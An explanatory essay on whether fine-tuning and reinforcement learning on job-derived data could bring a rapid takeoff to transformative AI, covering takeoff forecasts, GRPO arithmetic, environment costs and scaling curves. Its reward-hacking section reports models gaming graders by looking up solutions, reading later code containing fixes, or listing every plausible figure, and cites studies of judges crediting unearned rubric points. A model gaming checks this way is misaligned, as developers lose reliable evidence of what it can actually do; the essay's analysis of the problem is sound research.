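# Fine-tuning on economically relevant data: could it bring a rapid takeoff to transformative AI, and where is its ceiling?

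## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Fine-tuning is any further training that an AI model receives after its first, general training. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic first train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, on an enormous body of text. They then train it on narrower material to make it good at particular things. Much of that material now comes from paid work, including recordings of experts working in spreadsheets, programming tasks with tests attached, and working copies of office software in which a model can practise. If developers kept buying such material for one job after another, they might build AI within a few years that can do most of what people do for a living, or the gains might run out long before that.

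Recent progress has made the question more pressing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from "post-training", the developers' usual word for fine-tuning, and from extra computing power when models are used, rather than from larger models alone. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, describe simulated workplaces as central to how the leading developers now train their models. They cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on these simulations.

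"Economically relevant data" means the data developers draw from paid work: demonstrations, tasks, the tests that score them, and records of how people use AI on the job. The obvious comparison is with scaling alone, which means training with more computing power and more general data, without collecting data for particular jobs.

### One job, trained in three ways

Junior analysts at investment banks build financial models of companies, which are spreadsheets that project sales, costs and debt over several years and turn them into a valuation. Developers want AI to do this work. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build such financial models as training demonstrations, according to *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an analysis by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

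In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across billions or trillions of examples. According to Bengio and colleagues, these runs take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The training text includes textbooks on valuation, forum threads about broken formulas and many finished spreadsheets, so the trained model can explain what a discounted cash flow is. But the text rarely shows the work being done, such as the order in which an analyst pulls figures out of a company's filings, or the half hour spent finding out why the balance sheet is off by two million.

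Supervised fine-tuning supplies some of that. The developer records each step bankers take as they build financial models, then trains the AI to predict each next step from the steps before it. The learning rule is much the same as in pre-training, but the data are different. The AI learns the habits of a trade quickly by imitation, including the bankers' shortcuts and mistakes. The procedure doesn't measure whether the finished valuation is any good.

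Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on scores instead of demonstrations. The developer builds an RL environment, here a copy of a spreadsheet program with a folder of filings and an instruction, and writes a grader, which might check that the balance sheet balances, that the debt figures match the filings and that a change in assumed growth moves the valuation. The model attempts the task many times, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. This raises the average score of the model's own attempts, whereas imitation raises the probability that the model gives to an expert's steps. The model doesn't need to be shown a good attempt, but it must sometimes produce one, because if every attempt in a batch scores zero, the scores don't distinguish better steps from worse ones. RL works best where a program can check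 the answer, as in mathematics and code. Software can check the arithmetic in a financial model, but deciding whether 4% growth is a sensible assumption takes a written rubric or a judge.

### Transformative AI and takeoff

Transformative AI means AI able to do most economically valuable work, or AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Takeoff is the transition from AI that could do a modest share of economic work to AI that could do nearly all of it. A rapid takeoff takes months or a few years.

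Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, measured takeoff in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) as the time from when AI could readily take over 20% of the world's cognitive work to when it could take over 100%. Each task is weighted by its economic value in 2022, which keeps the endpoint from shifting as AI changes what work is worth. The measure leaves out physical labour, and it is hard to observe from outside because "readily" calls for judgement and nobody publishes a running tally.

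In Davidson's framework, how long the passage takes depends on the gap in effective compute between the 20% system and the 100% system, and on how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so a run with algorithms twice as efficient counts double. Davidson's best guess for the gap was a factor of 10,000, and he guessed that effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. At a constant rate, the time in years is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Fivefold growth closes the gap in a little under six years, and hundredfold growth closes it in two.

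The 10,000 figure is uncertain. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson took the distance between the AI of the day and estimates of human-level AI, then subtracted three orders of magnitude because the AI of the day was nowhere near 20%. That left nine orders of magnitude as the top of the range. For the bottom, a comparison of human brains suggested a gap of less than one order of magnitude between people who could do a fifth of jobs and people who could do the rest. His final distribution runs from one order of magnitude to nine and peaks around four. Assuming human-level AI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave about a 25% chance to a takeoff of under a year, 50% to under three years and 80% to under ten, and called the numbers "very much in flux". They also depend on how hard human-level AI is to build. When he cut the assumed training requirement by a factor of 100,000, the chance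 of a takeoff of under a year rose to about 40%.

These figures describe what AI could do, and deployment is slower. Davidson expected the rise in capability to take roughly three years, but expected the world to take about ten to go from using AI in 20% of economic tasks to using it in more than 95%, assuming the AI does what its developers intend. "Takeoff" below refers to capability unless otherwise noted.

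Astral Codex Ten explains that "can automate" in the definition meant being smart enough in principle, and that companies would still have to fine-tune the system for specific tasks and connect it to the necessary machinery. On this view, firms fine-tune on job data after the system is already capable enough. The proposal examined here instead treats that fine-tuning as the main driver of progress towards transformative AI.

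### Where the question came from

The best-known forecasts of the early 2020s did not treat job data as a separate factor. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Bio Anchors" report used three main quantities: the compute needed to train human-level AI with the algorithms of the time, estimated partly by comparison with brains and evolution; the rate at which better algorithms reduce that requirement; and the growth of the largest training runs. Davidson kept this structure and added research spending and AI's contribution to AI research. Epoch's "Direct Approach" replaced the biological comparisons with scaling laws, which are measured curves relating a model's errors to its size and training. With its default inputs, the median arrival date for transformative AI is 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*.

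In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) asked what a learning system would have to train on to become an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under the "easy paths hypothesis", many training environments lead to general intelligence, because it performs far better in them than narrow skill does and small improvements lead steadily towards it. Under the "hard paths hypothesis", such environments are rare, and most training produces only narrow skill, however much compute is used.

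Ngo thought people should take hard paths seriously, mainly because of the field's history. Researchers had expected chess, then Go, then the strategy game StarCraft to require general intelligence, but each time they got a system that was good only at the game. Ngo's explanation was that a network gets better at exactly what its feedback measures, and no score directly rewards skill at tasks outside the training set. Developers can widen the set, but they will never train on anything near the full range of tasks they want done. He also considered the objection that humans became generally intelligent without anyone designing their environment. He answered that only creatures whose environment happened to produce general intelligence could raise that objection. One of his examples resembles today's data business. An AI meant to produce new scientific theories might need thousands or millions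 of example theories to learn from, which would slow progress considerably even if someone could assemble them.

A commenter under the essay objected that no one had failed at Go because they lacked a Go simulator, and that researchers already had plenty of unsolved environments. Ngo granted that the claim was weak for 2020 and said he was thinking of the coming decades. As a test, he proposed asking whether anyone would know what to do with 10,000 times more compute and algorithms ten years ahead of their time. He also agreed that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had made environments look less important than he had thought, because a model trained only to predict text had turned out to be surprisingly general.

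For a few years that concession seemed to settle the matter, because training on general text kept improving the models. But the compute-centred forecasters had allowed that the type of data might matter. One of Davidson's reasons why automating 100% of the economy might be much harder than automating 20% was that AI would do best on tasks where human demonstrations are plentiful or where checking an answer is easier than producing it. If he was right, the first fifth of the economy to be automated would be the part with good data. In January 2024, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch still listed the central questions as open in *Some open questions of AI forecasting* (Sevilla, 2024): how much training on one kind of task improves another, how to measure the quality of data, and what it would take to train AI that can replace people in nearly all economic tasks.

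By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed to how much real-world data AI needs. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* presents the opposing views of Davidson, by then at Forethought, and Tom Reed, formerly of the research centre GovAI. Davidson expects AI to invent learning methods that need very little data. Reed replies that for many skills the data does not yet exist, because the knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run.

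### Three meanings of "ceiling"

People who say that fine-tuning will "hit a ceiling" can mean quite different things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

"Ceiling" may mean a task ceiling, which is the best result a model can reach on a job however much developers train it on that job. Suppose training on ten thousand valuation exercises raises the share of acceptable financial models an AI builds from 30% to 80%, and training on a hundred thousand raises it only to 84%. The task ceiling for that AI and that grader is then somewhere in the mid-eighties. A larger pre-trained model or a more discerning grader might raise it.

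"Ceiling" may mean a limit set by the people who supply the examples. Forethought calls this the "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or the things experts have built. Such data is better than a skilled undergraduate's demonstrations but worse than a future superintelligence's would be. The ceiling limits imitation most. Reinforcement learning can exceed it, because a grader can reward a solution that no expert ever produced. Forethought argues that environments already yield some data above the ceiling, since setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. It therefore expects a one-time slowdown at the ceiling, not a complete stop. This argument is persuasive for code but less so for valuations, because it may take five years to find out whether a valuation was right.

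Or they may mean a coverage ceiling, set by how much of the economy has suitable data. A model could be superb at every job it has trained on, but those jobs could still account for less than half of the world's payroll.

A roughly parallel distinction, which Forethought credits to Herbie Bradley, separates three kinds of missing data: quantity, quality and coverage. A developer short on quantity needs more of what it already has, such as further valuation exercises of the same difficulty. A developer short on quality needs examples of the same skill at a higher standard, such as a senior banker's work instead of a student's. A developer short on coverage needs data on knowledge or skills that its existing data doesn't show. Forethought's example is a developer that has finished Excel models but no record of anyone building one, so coverage can have gaps within a single job as well as between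 jobs. Each shortage requires buying different data, and a developer that tries to fix a coverage gap by buying more of the same will mostly waste the money.

### What would make the answer yes

Fine-tuning on economically relevant data could bring a rapid takeoff only if the performance ceiling for most kinds of work is close to or above the level of a competent professional, and if human-quality examples do not limit that ceiling.

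The skills must also spread across the economy. The cost of this is roughly the number of separate skills that need data, times the number of examples each one takes, times the price of an example. Transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that were not in the training, reduces the number of skills that need data. If practice on company valuations also makes a model better at pricing insurance, the developer can skip much of the insurance data. Greater sample efficiency, meaning that a learner needs less data to pick up a skill, reduces the number of examples. A teenager learns to drive in something like 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed many orders of magnitude more, according to Transformer. Skills could spread through broad transfer, or through coverage cheap enough for developers to pay for it job by job. With neither, fine-tuning produces a growing collection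 of narrow specialists.

Discussions of this question easily skip the requirement that the takeoff be rapid. Developers have been buying more and better training environments for some time, so the measured pace of AI progress already includes the effect of those purchases. To count as rapid, a takeoff driven by economic data would have to beat that pace. *Trust me bro just one more RL scale*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly dismisses the idea that better environments will make progress faster than the existing trend. Progress could still be fast without such an acceleration. The essay's naive extrapolation of the trend has AI completing, within three years, half of the self-contained and easily checked tasks that take a human professional a month.

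## How paid work is turned into training data

Barber and Denain describe a finance task that shows how the instruction, the environment and the grader fit together. A model has to find the five-year compound annual growth rate for a list of companies, using a working copy of a Bloomberg terminal, the system traders and analysts use to look up company data.

### One task, from the expert to the weights

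Someone who knows the work writes the instruction, which needs to have one right answer. "Growth" could mean growth in revenue or in profit, and measuring five years of growth requires six annual figures, because the first is only the starting point. Suppose the expert chooses revenue, and one company's revenue rose from $200 million to $322.1 million over five years. The annual growth rate is the fifth root of 322.1/200, minus one, which is 10%. A model that divides the total growth by five gets 12.2%, and a model that counts six years instead of five gets 8.3%. The expert calculates the correct figures in advance, so a few lines of code can grade the model's answers by comparing them with those figures, allowing for rounding.

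Engineers build the environment, which consists of the imitation screens, the data behind them and the actions open to the model, such as typing a query or opening a page. Each attempt runs in a fresh copy so that attempts can't affect each other. Developers run many copies at once. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a system that manages hundreds of thousands simultaneously.

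The model then attempts the task several times, say eight. The attempts differ because the model picks each next word or action partly at random. Suppose two attempts return the right figures and score 1, and the other six score 0. A widely used method for turning such scores into training is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It gives each attempt an "advantage":

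advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each pass gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.43, about −0.58. An older method, PPO, trains another model, typically of comparable size, to predict how well an attempt should score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need the extra model.

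Finally, training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Each word or word fragment is assigned the value of its whole attempt, +1.73 for a pass or −0.58 for a fail, which determines how strongly the adjustment raises or lowers its probability. GRPO limits how far a single update can change these probabilities and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

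This is a crude way to assign credit. If a successful attempt opened three irrelevant pages before it found the revenue figures, training also makes opening those pages more likely. Over thousands of attempts, irrelevant steps also appear in failed attempts, so the effects should largely cancel. *DeepSeekMath* also explored a version that scores each reasoning step, but that requires a grader that can judge unfinished work.

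The balance between passes and failures determines how hard each attempt pushes:

| Passes out of 8 | Mean score | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

When all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. The standard deviation is also zero, so practical versions put a small minimum in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the method, points out that the exact values also depend on conventions. If the programmer uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, the +1.73 becomes +1.62.

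This arithmetic explains much of what developers want from a task. Several people told Barber and Denain that they look for a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. With a true pass rate of 2%, every attempt fails in about 85% of groups of eight, but in only about 27% of groups of 64, so hard tasks are usable if the developer runs more attempts. One researcher suggested dropping a task once the model passes it around 70% of the time. At that rate, about 94% of groups of eight would still contain both passes and failures, so the reason is presumably that harder tasks are a better use of the computing power.

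### A published example

Commercial developers rarely describe this process for office work in detail, but an academic group has published a complete example. In *Spreadsheet-RL*, Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to edit Excel workbooks. Their tasks came from a public help forum where people upload a workbook with a problem and others suggest solutions. They extracted 5,928 tasks from 18,855 threads. AI coding agents read each thread and carried out the solution to produce a reference workbook, and automatic filters removed those with errors. The grader opens the model's finished workbook in Excel, recalculates it and gives credit only if every cell in the relevant region matches the reference, with a small tolerance for numbers.

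After 60 training steps, the share of tasks the model solved in a single attempt on SpreadsheetBench, a public test, rose from 19.3% to 23.4%, and the average number of turns per task fell from roughly 20 to about 11. The paper's headline gain, from 12.0% to 23.4%, includes 7.3 percentage points that came from better instructions and spreadsheet tools before any training. No human expert checked the reference workbooks, so where the coding agent got a solution wrong, the grader would reject correct work and could reward work that made the same mistake.

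### What different records of work can teach

Expert demonstrations show the AI steps it might never produce by itself, which helps most on tasks where all its own attempts would score zero. People in the industry also told Barber and Denain that demonstrations are more practical where a good example is easy to get but a reliable grader is not. But an expert building a financial model seldom makes the mistakes the AI will make, so the demonstrations contain little about recovering from them.

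Developers therefore often combine fine-tuning on worked examples with reinforcement learning. *Agent-R²* (2026), a paper on training a small model to produce office documents, used 3,000 worked examples to teach the model to inspect files and operate tools. It then used reinforcement learning on 1,000 separate tasks, scored on the finished document, to encourage the model to recover from errors. DeepSeek trains a separate specialist model for each domain, first with fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning using GRPO, and merges more than ten of these specialists into one model.

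Recordings of people at work capture steps that finished documents leave out. Scale AI's sales catalogue, *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, offers step-by-step recordings of professionals using desktop office software. But if an analyst changes a growth assumption from 6% to 4% after a phone call, the recording shows the new number but not the reason for it. Such recordings are also hard to get for much of the economy. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model intended to do office work in Korean, gives two reasons: real office work is proprietary, and human demonstrations don't scale across hundreds of occupations. The model's developers used software to generate tasks instead.

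Software engineering is unusual because its records can be used to test a model's work. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that data vendors spend heavily on companies' code repositories, which contain old bugs and the engineers' fixes. An AI developer can restore the code to its state before a fix, ask the model to repair it and check whether the repair works. A law firm also keeps drafts and final contracts, but no program can run them to check whether the final version was better.

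AI companies can learn what customers want done from records of how people use their products. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can build training tasks from its users' data. But usage records cover only the work that people already bring to an AI. Also, when a user accepts an AI's work, that is weak evidence that the work was right, especially if the user couldn't have done it without help.

### What tasks cost and why good ones are scarce

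For their early 2026 study of this market, Barber and Denain heard from 18 people at environment startups and at established and newer AI developers, half in calls and half in writing. The prices are rough because the sample is small and many of these people sell the product they were describing, though several independently gave similar figures.

A task typically costs $200 to $2,000. A complex software engineering task can cost $20,000, though this is rare. Environments cost more, but each can support hundreds of tasks. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee put a high-quality copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack at around $300,000. Developers pay four to five times as much for a product that no competitor can buy.

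If an environment costs $300,000 and supports 300 tasks that cost $1,000 each, the developer pays $2,000 per task in total. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers also spend around $2,400 per task on computing power for training. A faulty task bought for $200 can therefore waste more than ten times its price in computing power.

Mathematics and coding came first, and interviewees saw major growth in "enterprise workflows", such as filing an expense report, updating customer records or making slides from a brief. One founder thought developers concentrate on work that is both valuable and quantifiable, which describes office procedures well. Coding tasks are also becoming more like a job, as newer environments include the issue tracker and other tools an engineer would have open, rather than a single bug with tests attached. Interest is growing in longer tasks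 that run across several programs.

The main bottleneck was quality control. Founders said that finding experts is not that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. For example, contractors may use a chatbot to write the tasks, and someone has to catch it. Buyers face the same problem. A researcher at one AI developer complained that most of the imitation websites on offer are too buggy to be useful, and ChinaTalk reports that Chinese developers have bought the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know those products work. A developer with more money can therefore order more tasks quickly, but may not get more good ones at the same rate.

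Data vendors are more optimistic. In July 2026, Mercor, one of the largest, bought Deeptune, which had copied hundreds of business applications for AI training. According to *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026), Mercor's chief executive wrote that a model can now learn almost any task "that can be clearly defined and scored". He has a commercial interest in saying so, and much paid work does not meet that condition.

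### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. In coding environments, models have looked up the solution online or read later versions of the code that already contained the fix. In the terminal task, an engineer might leave the file of correct growth rates somewhere the model can open it. Or the grader might accept any answer that contains the right figure, so a model could pass by listing every plausible figure.

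GRPO uses only the score, so it treats such an attempt the same as an honest one with the same score. If a task is too hard for the model and one attempt in 64 gets the score by a trick, that attempt receives an advantage of about +7.9 and each honest failure receives about −0.13. Training then reinforces only the trick, so very hard tasks need the most careful graders.

The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, even though models had improved in this respect over the previous year. One founder said that checking that a grader resists it takes "many many iterations". Making a grader stricter can also lead it to reject good work. The spreadsheet study, for example, required every cell to match exactly, which gives no credit to an analyst who puts a correct answer in a different place.

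### Work with no clear test

For most real-world tasks, no program can verify the result, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading methods. The usual substitute is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judging model applies to each attempt. Experts often write the criteria. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold describes a doctor who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks questions drawn from her practice and grades the answers against a rubric she developed with other doctors.

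A rubric for an investment memo might give 3 points for naming the company's main risks and 2 for reconciling its debt with the filings, and set a penalty of 2 for an invented figure. One common formula adds the points for what the memo gets right to the points for the faults it avoids, then divides by the total of 7. A memo that names the risks, omits the debt reconciliation and contains no invented figures scores 5/7, or 0.71. A blank page scores 2/7 because it also contains no invented figures. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) avoids rewarding a blank page by subtracting penalties only when the fault occurs and never letting the score fall below zero.

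Rubrics give partial credit, so a model can learn from eight attempts that are all imperfect in different ways. They also make training sensitive to inconsistent scoring by the judge. If four memos score 0.70 and four score 0.72, the standard deviation is 0.01, so GRPO assigns advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if half had failed and half had passed. The model is then training on noise if the 0.02 difference came from the judge's inconsistency.

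In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, which sells training data, measured how often a model gets credit it hasn't earned. They trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judging model to apply the rubrics, and had a panel of three leading models re-mark the answers. With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the model's newly credited criteria at the first measurement and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Typically, the weak judge had accepted half of a two-part requirement or credited a claim that the answer only implied.

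A better judge solved only part of the problem. Using the rubric, the panel preferred the strong-judge medical model to its untrained starting point on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the rubrics, in which about 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Their explanation is plausible, because listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. But they didn't test it by changing the weights, and the final verdicts come from other AI models, not from doctors.

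Other work is more encouraging. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports substantial improvements from modest amounts of data when experts write the rubrics. Developers have also reduced how much they leave to the judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues split each rubric by criterion. If a criterion has a definite answer, a model extracts the relevant figure without seeing the correct one, and a program checks it. A judge assesses only the remaining criteria. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes a set of 50 office tasks in which such programmed checks carry 70% to 95% of the grading weight. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on another Chinese model, describes comparing each answer with a fixed reference answer and penalising excessive length, which addresses one of the faults that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

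These methods help most where experts agree on what good work is and can write it down. Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon* to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. Its chief executive told Gold this was difficult because people disagree about what is funny and humour varies from place to place. Software has a milder version of the problem, because programs that pass the same tests can differ greatly in how well they are designed. The growth forecast in an investment memo is harder still to grade, because nobody will know for years whether it was right.

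## How gains grow with more data and more training

A developer who has trained a model on 2,000 graded office tasks and is deciding whether to buy 20,000 more needs to know how fast the returns shrink. In most of the cases that researchers have measured, improving by the same amount again takes several times as much data or computing power as it did the first time. But each measurement usually covers only one set of tasks and one training method, and changing either can improve results at every level of data or computing power.

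### Power laws for imitation

Danny Hernandez and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), measured how much fine-tuning data pre-training saves. They trained models to predict Python code, some from scratch and some after pre-training on ordinary text, and fitted this formula to the results:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

Here D_F is the amount of Python data used in fine-tuning, N is the number of weights in the model, and k, α and β are constants. D_T is the additional Python data that a model trained from scratch would need to match the pre-trained one. The exponent α was about 0.18, so increasing the fine-tuning data tenfold multiplies D_T by 10^0.18, or about 1.5.

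Suppose a developer has one unit of Python data and pre-training is worth another 100. The model performs as if it had trained from scratch on 101 units. With ten units of Python data, pre-training is worth 151, for a total of 161, so ten times the data multiplies the total by only 1.6. The exponent for model size, β, was about 0.38, so making the model ten times larger raises D_T, the amount of data pre-training is worth, slightly more than a hundred times the fine-tuning data would. The formula describes cases where fine-tuning data is scarce.

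Biao Zhang and colleagues, in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (2024), fitted a related law to translation and summarisation. It describes the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the examples. For a given model, their law takes the form:

loss = E + K ÷ D^c

D is the amount of fine-tuning data, and K and c are constants. E is the loss that remains no matter how much of this data is added, and the loss above E is the reducible loss. If c is 0.1, ten times the data multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.1, or 0.79, which cuts it by about 21%. A hundred times the data cuts it by 37%, and a thousand times cuts it by half. Halving it again takes another thousandfold increase in data.

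Some developers now fine-tune on hundreds of billions of tokens (words or word fragments), far more than in the scarce-data conditions that Hernandez and colleagues studied. Their formula suggests that pre-training should matter less as fine-tuning data grows. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026) tested an extreme case by training models, some with no pre-training, on about 100 billion tokens of worked solutions to mathematics or programming problems. A model with 14 billion weights and no pre-training solved 51% of the problems on a competitive programming test, while the fully pre-trained version solved 60%. For most of the models, less than a thousandth of the usual pre-training closed between 25% and 84% of the gap between no pre-training and full pre-training.

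So enough task-specific data can replace much of the general training, at least for competition mathematics and programming. Hassid and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks require little knowledge of the world. A tax adviser's work requires more, so the gap left by less general training would presumably be wider there.

### Eleven times the office tasks

Public measurements of how much models improve at office work with more training data are rare. *NexForge* (Zhao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) provides one. AI agents start from a written description of a kind of work, research what it involves, invent tasks and assemble the files for them. A strong "teacher" model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then attempts the tasks, and a smaller model with 35 billion weights learns to imitate its recorded attempts.

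The researchers tested the smaller model on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. An AI judge compared its work with that of other models, and each model received an Elo rating, as in chess, based on the results. A model rated d points above another has an expected win rate of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)) against it, counting a tie as half a win. The researchers fixed the rating of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 1000, and the later GPT-5.4 scored 1667.

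| Training | Elo | Expected win rate against GPT-5.1 | Expected win rate against GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on office tasks | 813 | 25% | under 1% |
| 2,000 tasks | 1338 | 87% | 13% |
| 22,000 tasks | 1384 | 90% | 16% |

The first 2,000 tasks added 525 points, enough for the trained model to win about 95% of comparisons with the untrained version. The next 20,000 added 46 points, enough to win 57% of comparisons with the 2,000-task version. The 95% confidence intervals for the two trained models overlap slightly (1312–1364 and 1358–1410), so the second gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

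The larger run used eleven times as many tasks but only 3.7 times as many records. In the smaller run, the teacher attempted each task three times, leaving 5,940 usable records. In the larger run it attempted each task once, giving 22,000. The larger set therefore had more variety but less repetition, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

Imitation may also explain some of the flattening. Zhao and colleagues had no graders for their tasks, so they kept the teacher's incomplete attempts as well as its good ones. The smaller model may therefore be nearing the limit set by its teacher, which here is an AI instead of a human expert.

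The same model's gains also slowed on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of technical work done by typing commands. It solved 22.5% of tasks before this training, 43.8% after training on 2,000 tasks, 52.0% after 3,600 and 58.4% after 43,200. Going from 2,000 tasks to 3,600 added 8.2 percentage points, while the twelvefold increase from 3,600 to 43,200 added only 6.4. Here too the largest run used one attempt per task instead of three, and its score comes from a single test run.

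Whether the extra data is worth buying depends on its price. At the $2,000 per expert-written task calculated earlier, the additional 20,000 tasks would cost $40 million and yield 46 Elo points. A developer would hesitate to pay that much, but might pay for the same number of tasks generated by software.

### The S-shaped curve in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning produces a differently shaped curve, partly because researchers usually measure it by the share of attempts that pass, which can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that this curve fitted their runs:

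R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after using computing power C, and R0 is the starting pass rate. A is the asymptote, the level the pass rate approaches but never exceeds. C_mid is the computing power needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

Take a model that starts at 0.2 on some set of tasks, with an asymptote of 0.8 and a B of 1:

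| Computing power, as a multiple of C_mid | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | – |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

A developer that stops at a tenth of C_mid would conclude that the training barely works. After two large gains in a row, a developer that stops at ten times C_mid might expect a third, but the next tenfold increase adds only 0.05 to the pass rate. No amount of this training will be enough for work that is only useful at a pass rate of 0.95.

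Khatri and colleagues tested the formula using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour). They trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 to measure progress. They first compared individual design choices in runs of around 4,000 GPU-hours, then combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed its components one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. In these longer runs, they fitted the curve to the first half and used it to predict the second. Their largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely predicted the rest.

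Several choices changed the asymptote of performance, including the rule that converts scores into weight updates. Larger batches of problems and longer answers raised it but slowed progress at first, so smaller batches and shorter answers would have looked better in a short trial. A larger model had a much higher asymptote and surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

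The most surprising change was a reduction in rounding error. The software that generated the model's attempts and the software that adjusted its weights calculated slightly different probabilities for the same words. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch, and A rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Anyone who had fitted a curve to the earlier runs might have mistaken 0.52 for the limit of what the model could learn.

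Other choices mainly changed how fast the model approached the asymptote. These included how training averages its adjustments across attempts, scales the advantages, and keeps chips busy while the model writes new attempts.

The two groups overlap somewhat. The paper lists the selection and ordering of problems as affecting speed, but in one of its experiments, dropping problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the asymptote, A. When the researchers removed single components from the finished recipe, most versions ended up near the same A, even the one with less precise arithmetic. Three repeat runs gave a margin of error of about ±0.02 for A. The effect of a choice therefore depends on the rest of the recipe.

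### Whether the curve has to flatten

An S-curve has a ceiling built into its formula, so a good fit doesn't prove that the ceiling exists. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-curve with a log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same gain, without limit. They trained one copy of a model with 14 billion weights on 48,000 mathematics problems, and another copy on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. Both laws fitted the first 200 training steps almost equally well.

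The worked example above shows why this happens. Between about a third of C_mid and three times C_mid, the S-curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic scale. Extending a straight line through that stretch gives a pass rate of 0.81 at ten times C_mid, compared with 0.75 on the S-curve. At a hundred times C_mid, the line gives 1.12, which is impossible. If a run ends on the straight stretch, we can't tell from its results whether gains follow the line or the S-curve.

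Cheng and colleagues therefore continued both runs to 350 steps, using almost twice the computing power. The mathematics-only model's scores stayed closer to the straight line, while those of the model trained on both subjects flattened and fell increasingly below it. Each result is weak evidence because it comes from one run over a narrow range. The researchers think the plateau typically appears only at amounts of computing power far beyond most training budgets. They also cite Meta, which reported log-linear gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model. A pass rate can't exceed 100% and may level off sooner, but a developer may be able to increase the computing power spent on a set of tasks tenfold several more times before that limit matters.

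### More examples can raise the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues state their formula for a fixed model and fixed training data. In their experiments, they used additional computing power to train on the same problems again. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, tested how changing the data affects the asymptote. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 1,000, 102,000 or 889,000 worked solutions, all written by a stronger AI. Then they applied reinforcement learning and fitted the same kind of S-curve to the results.

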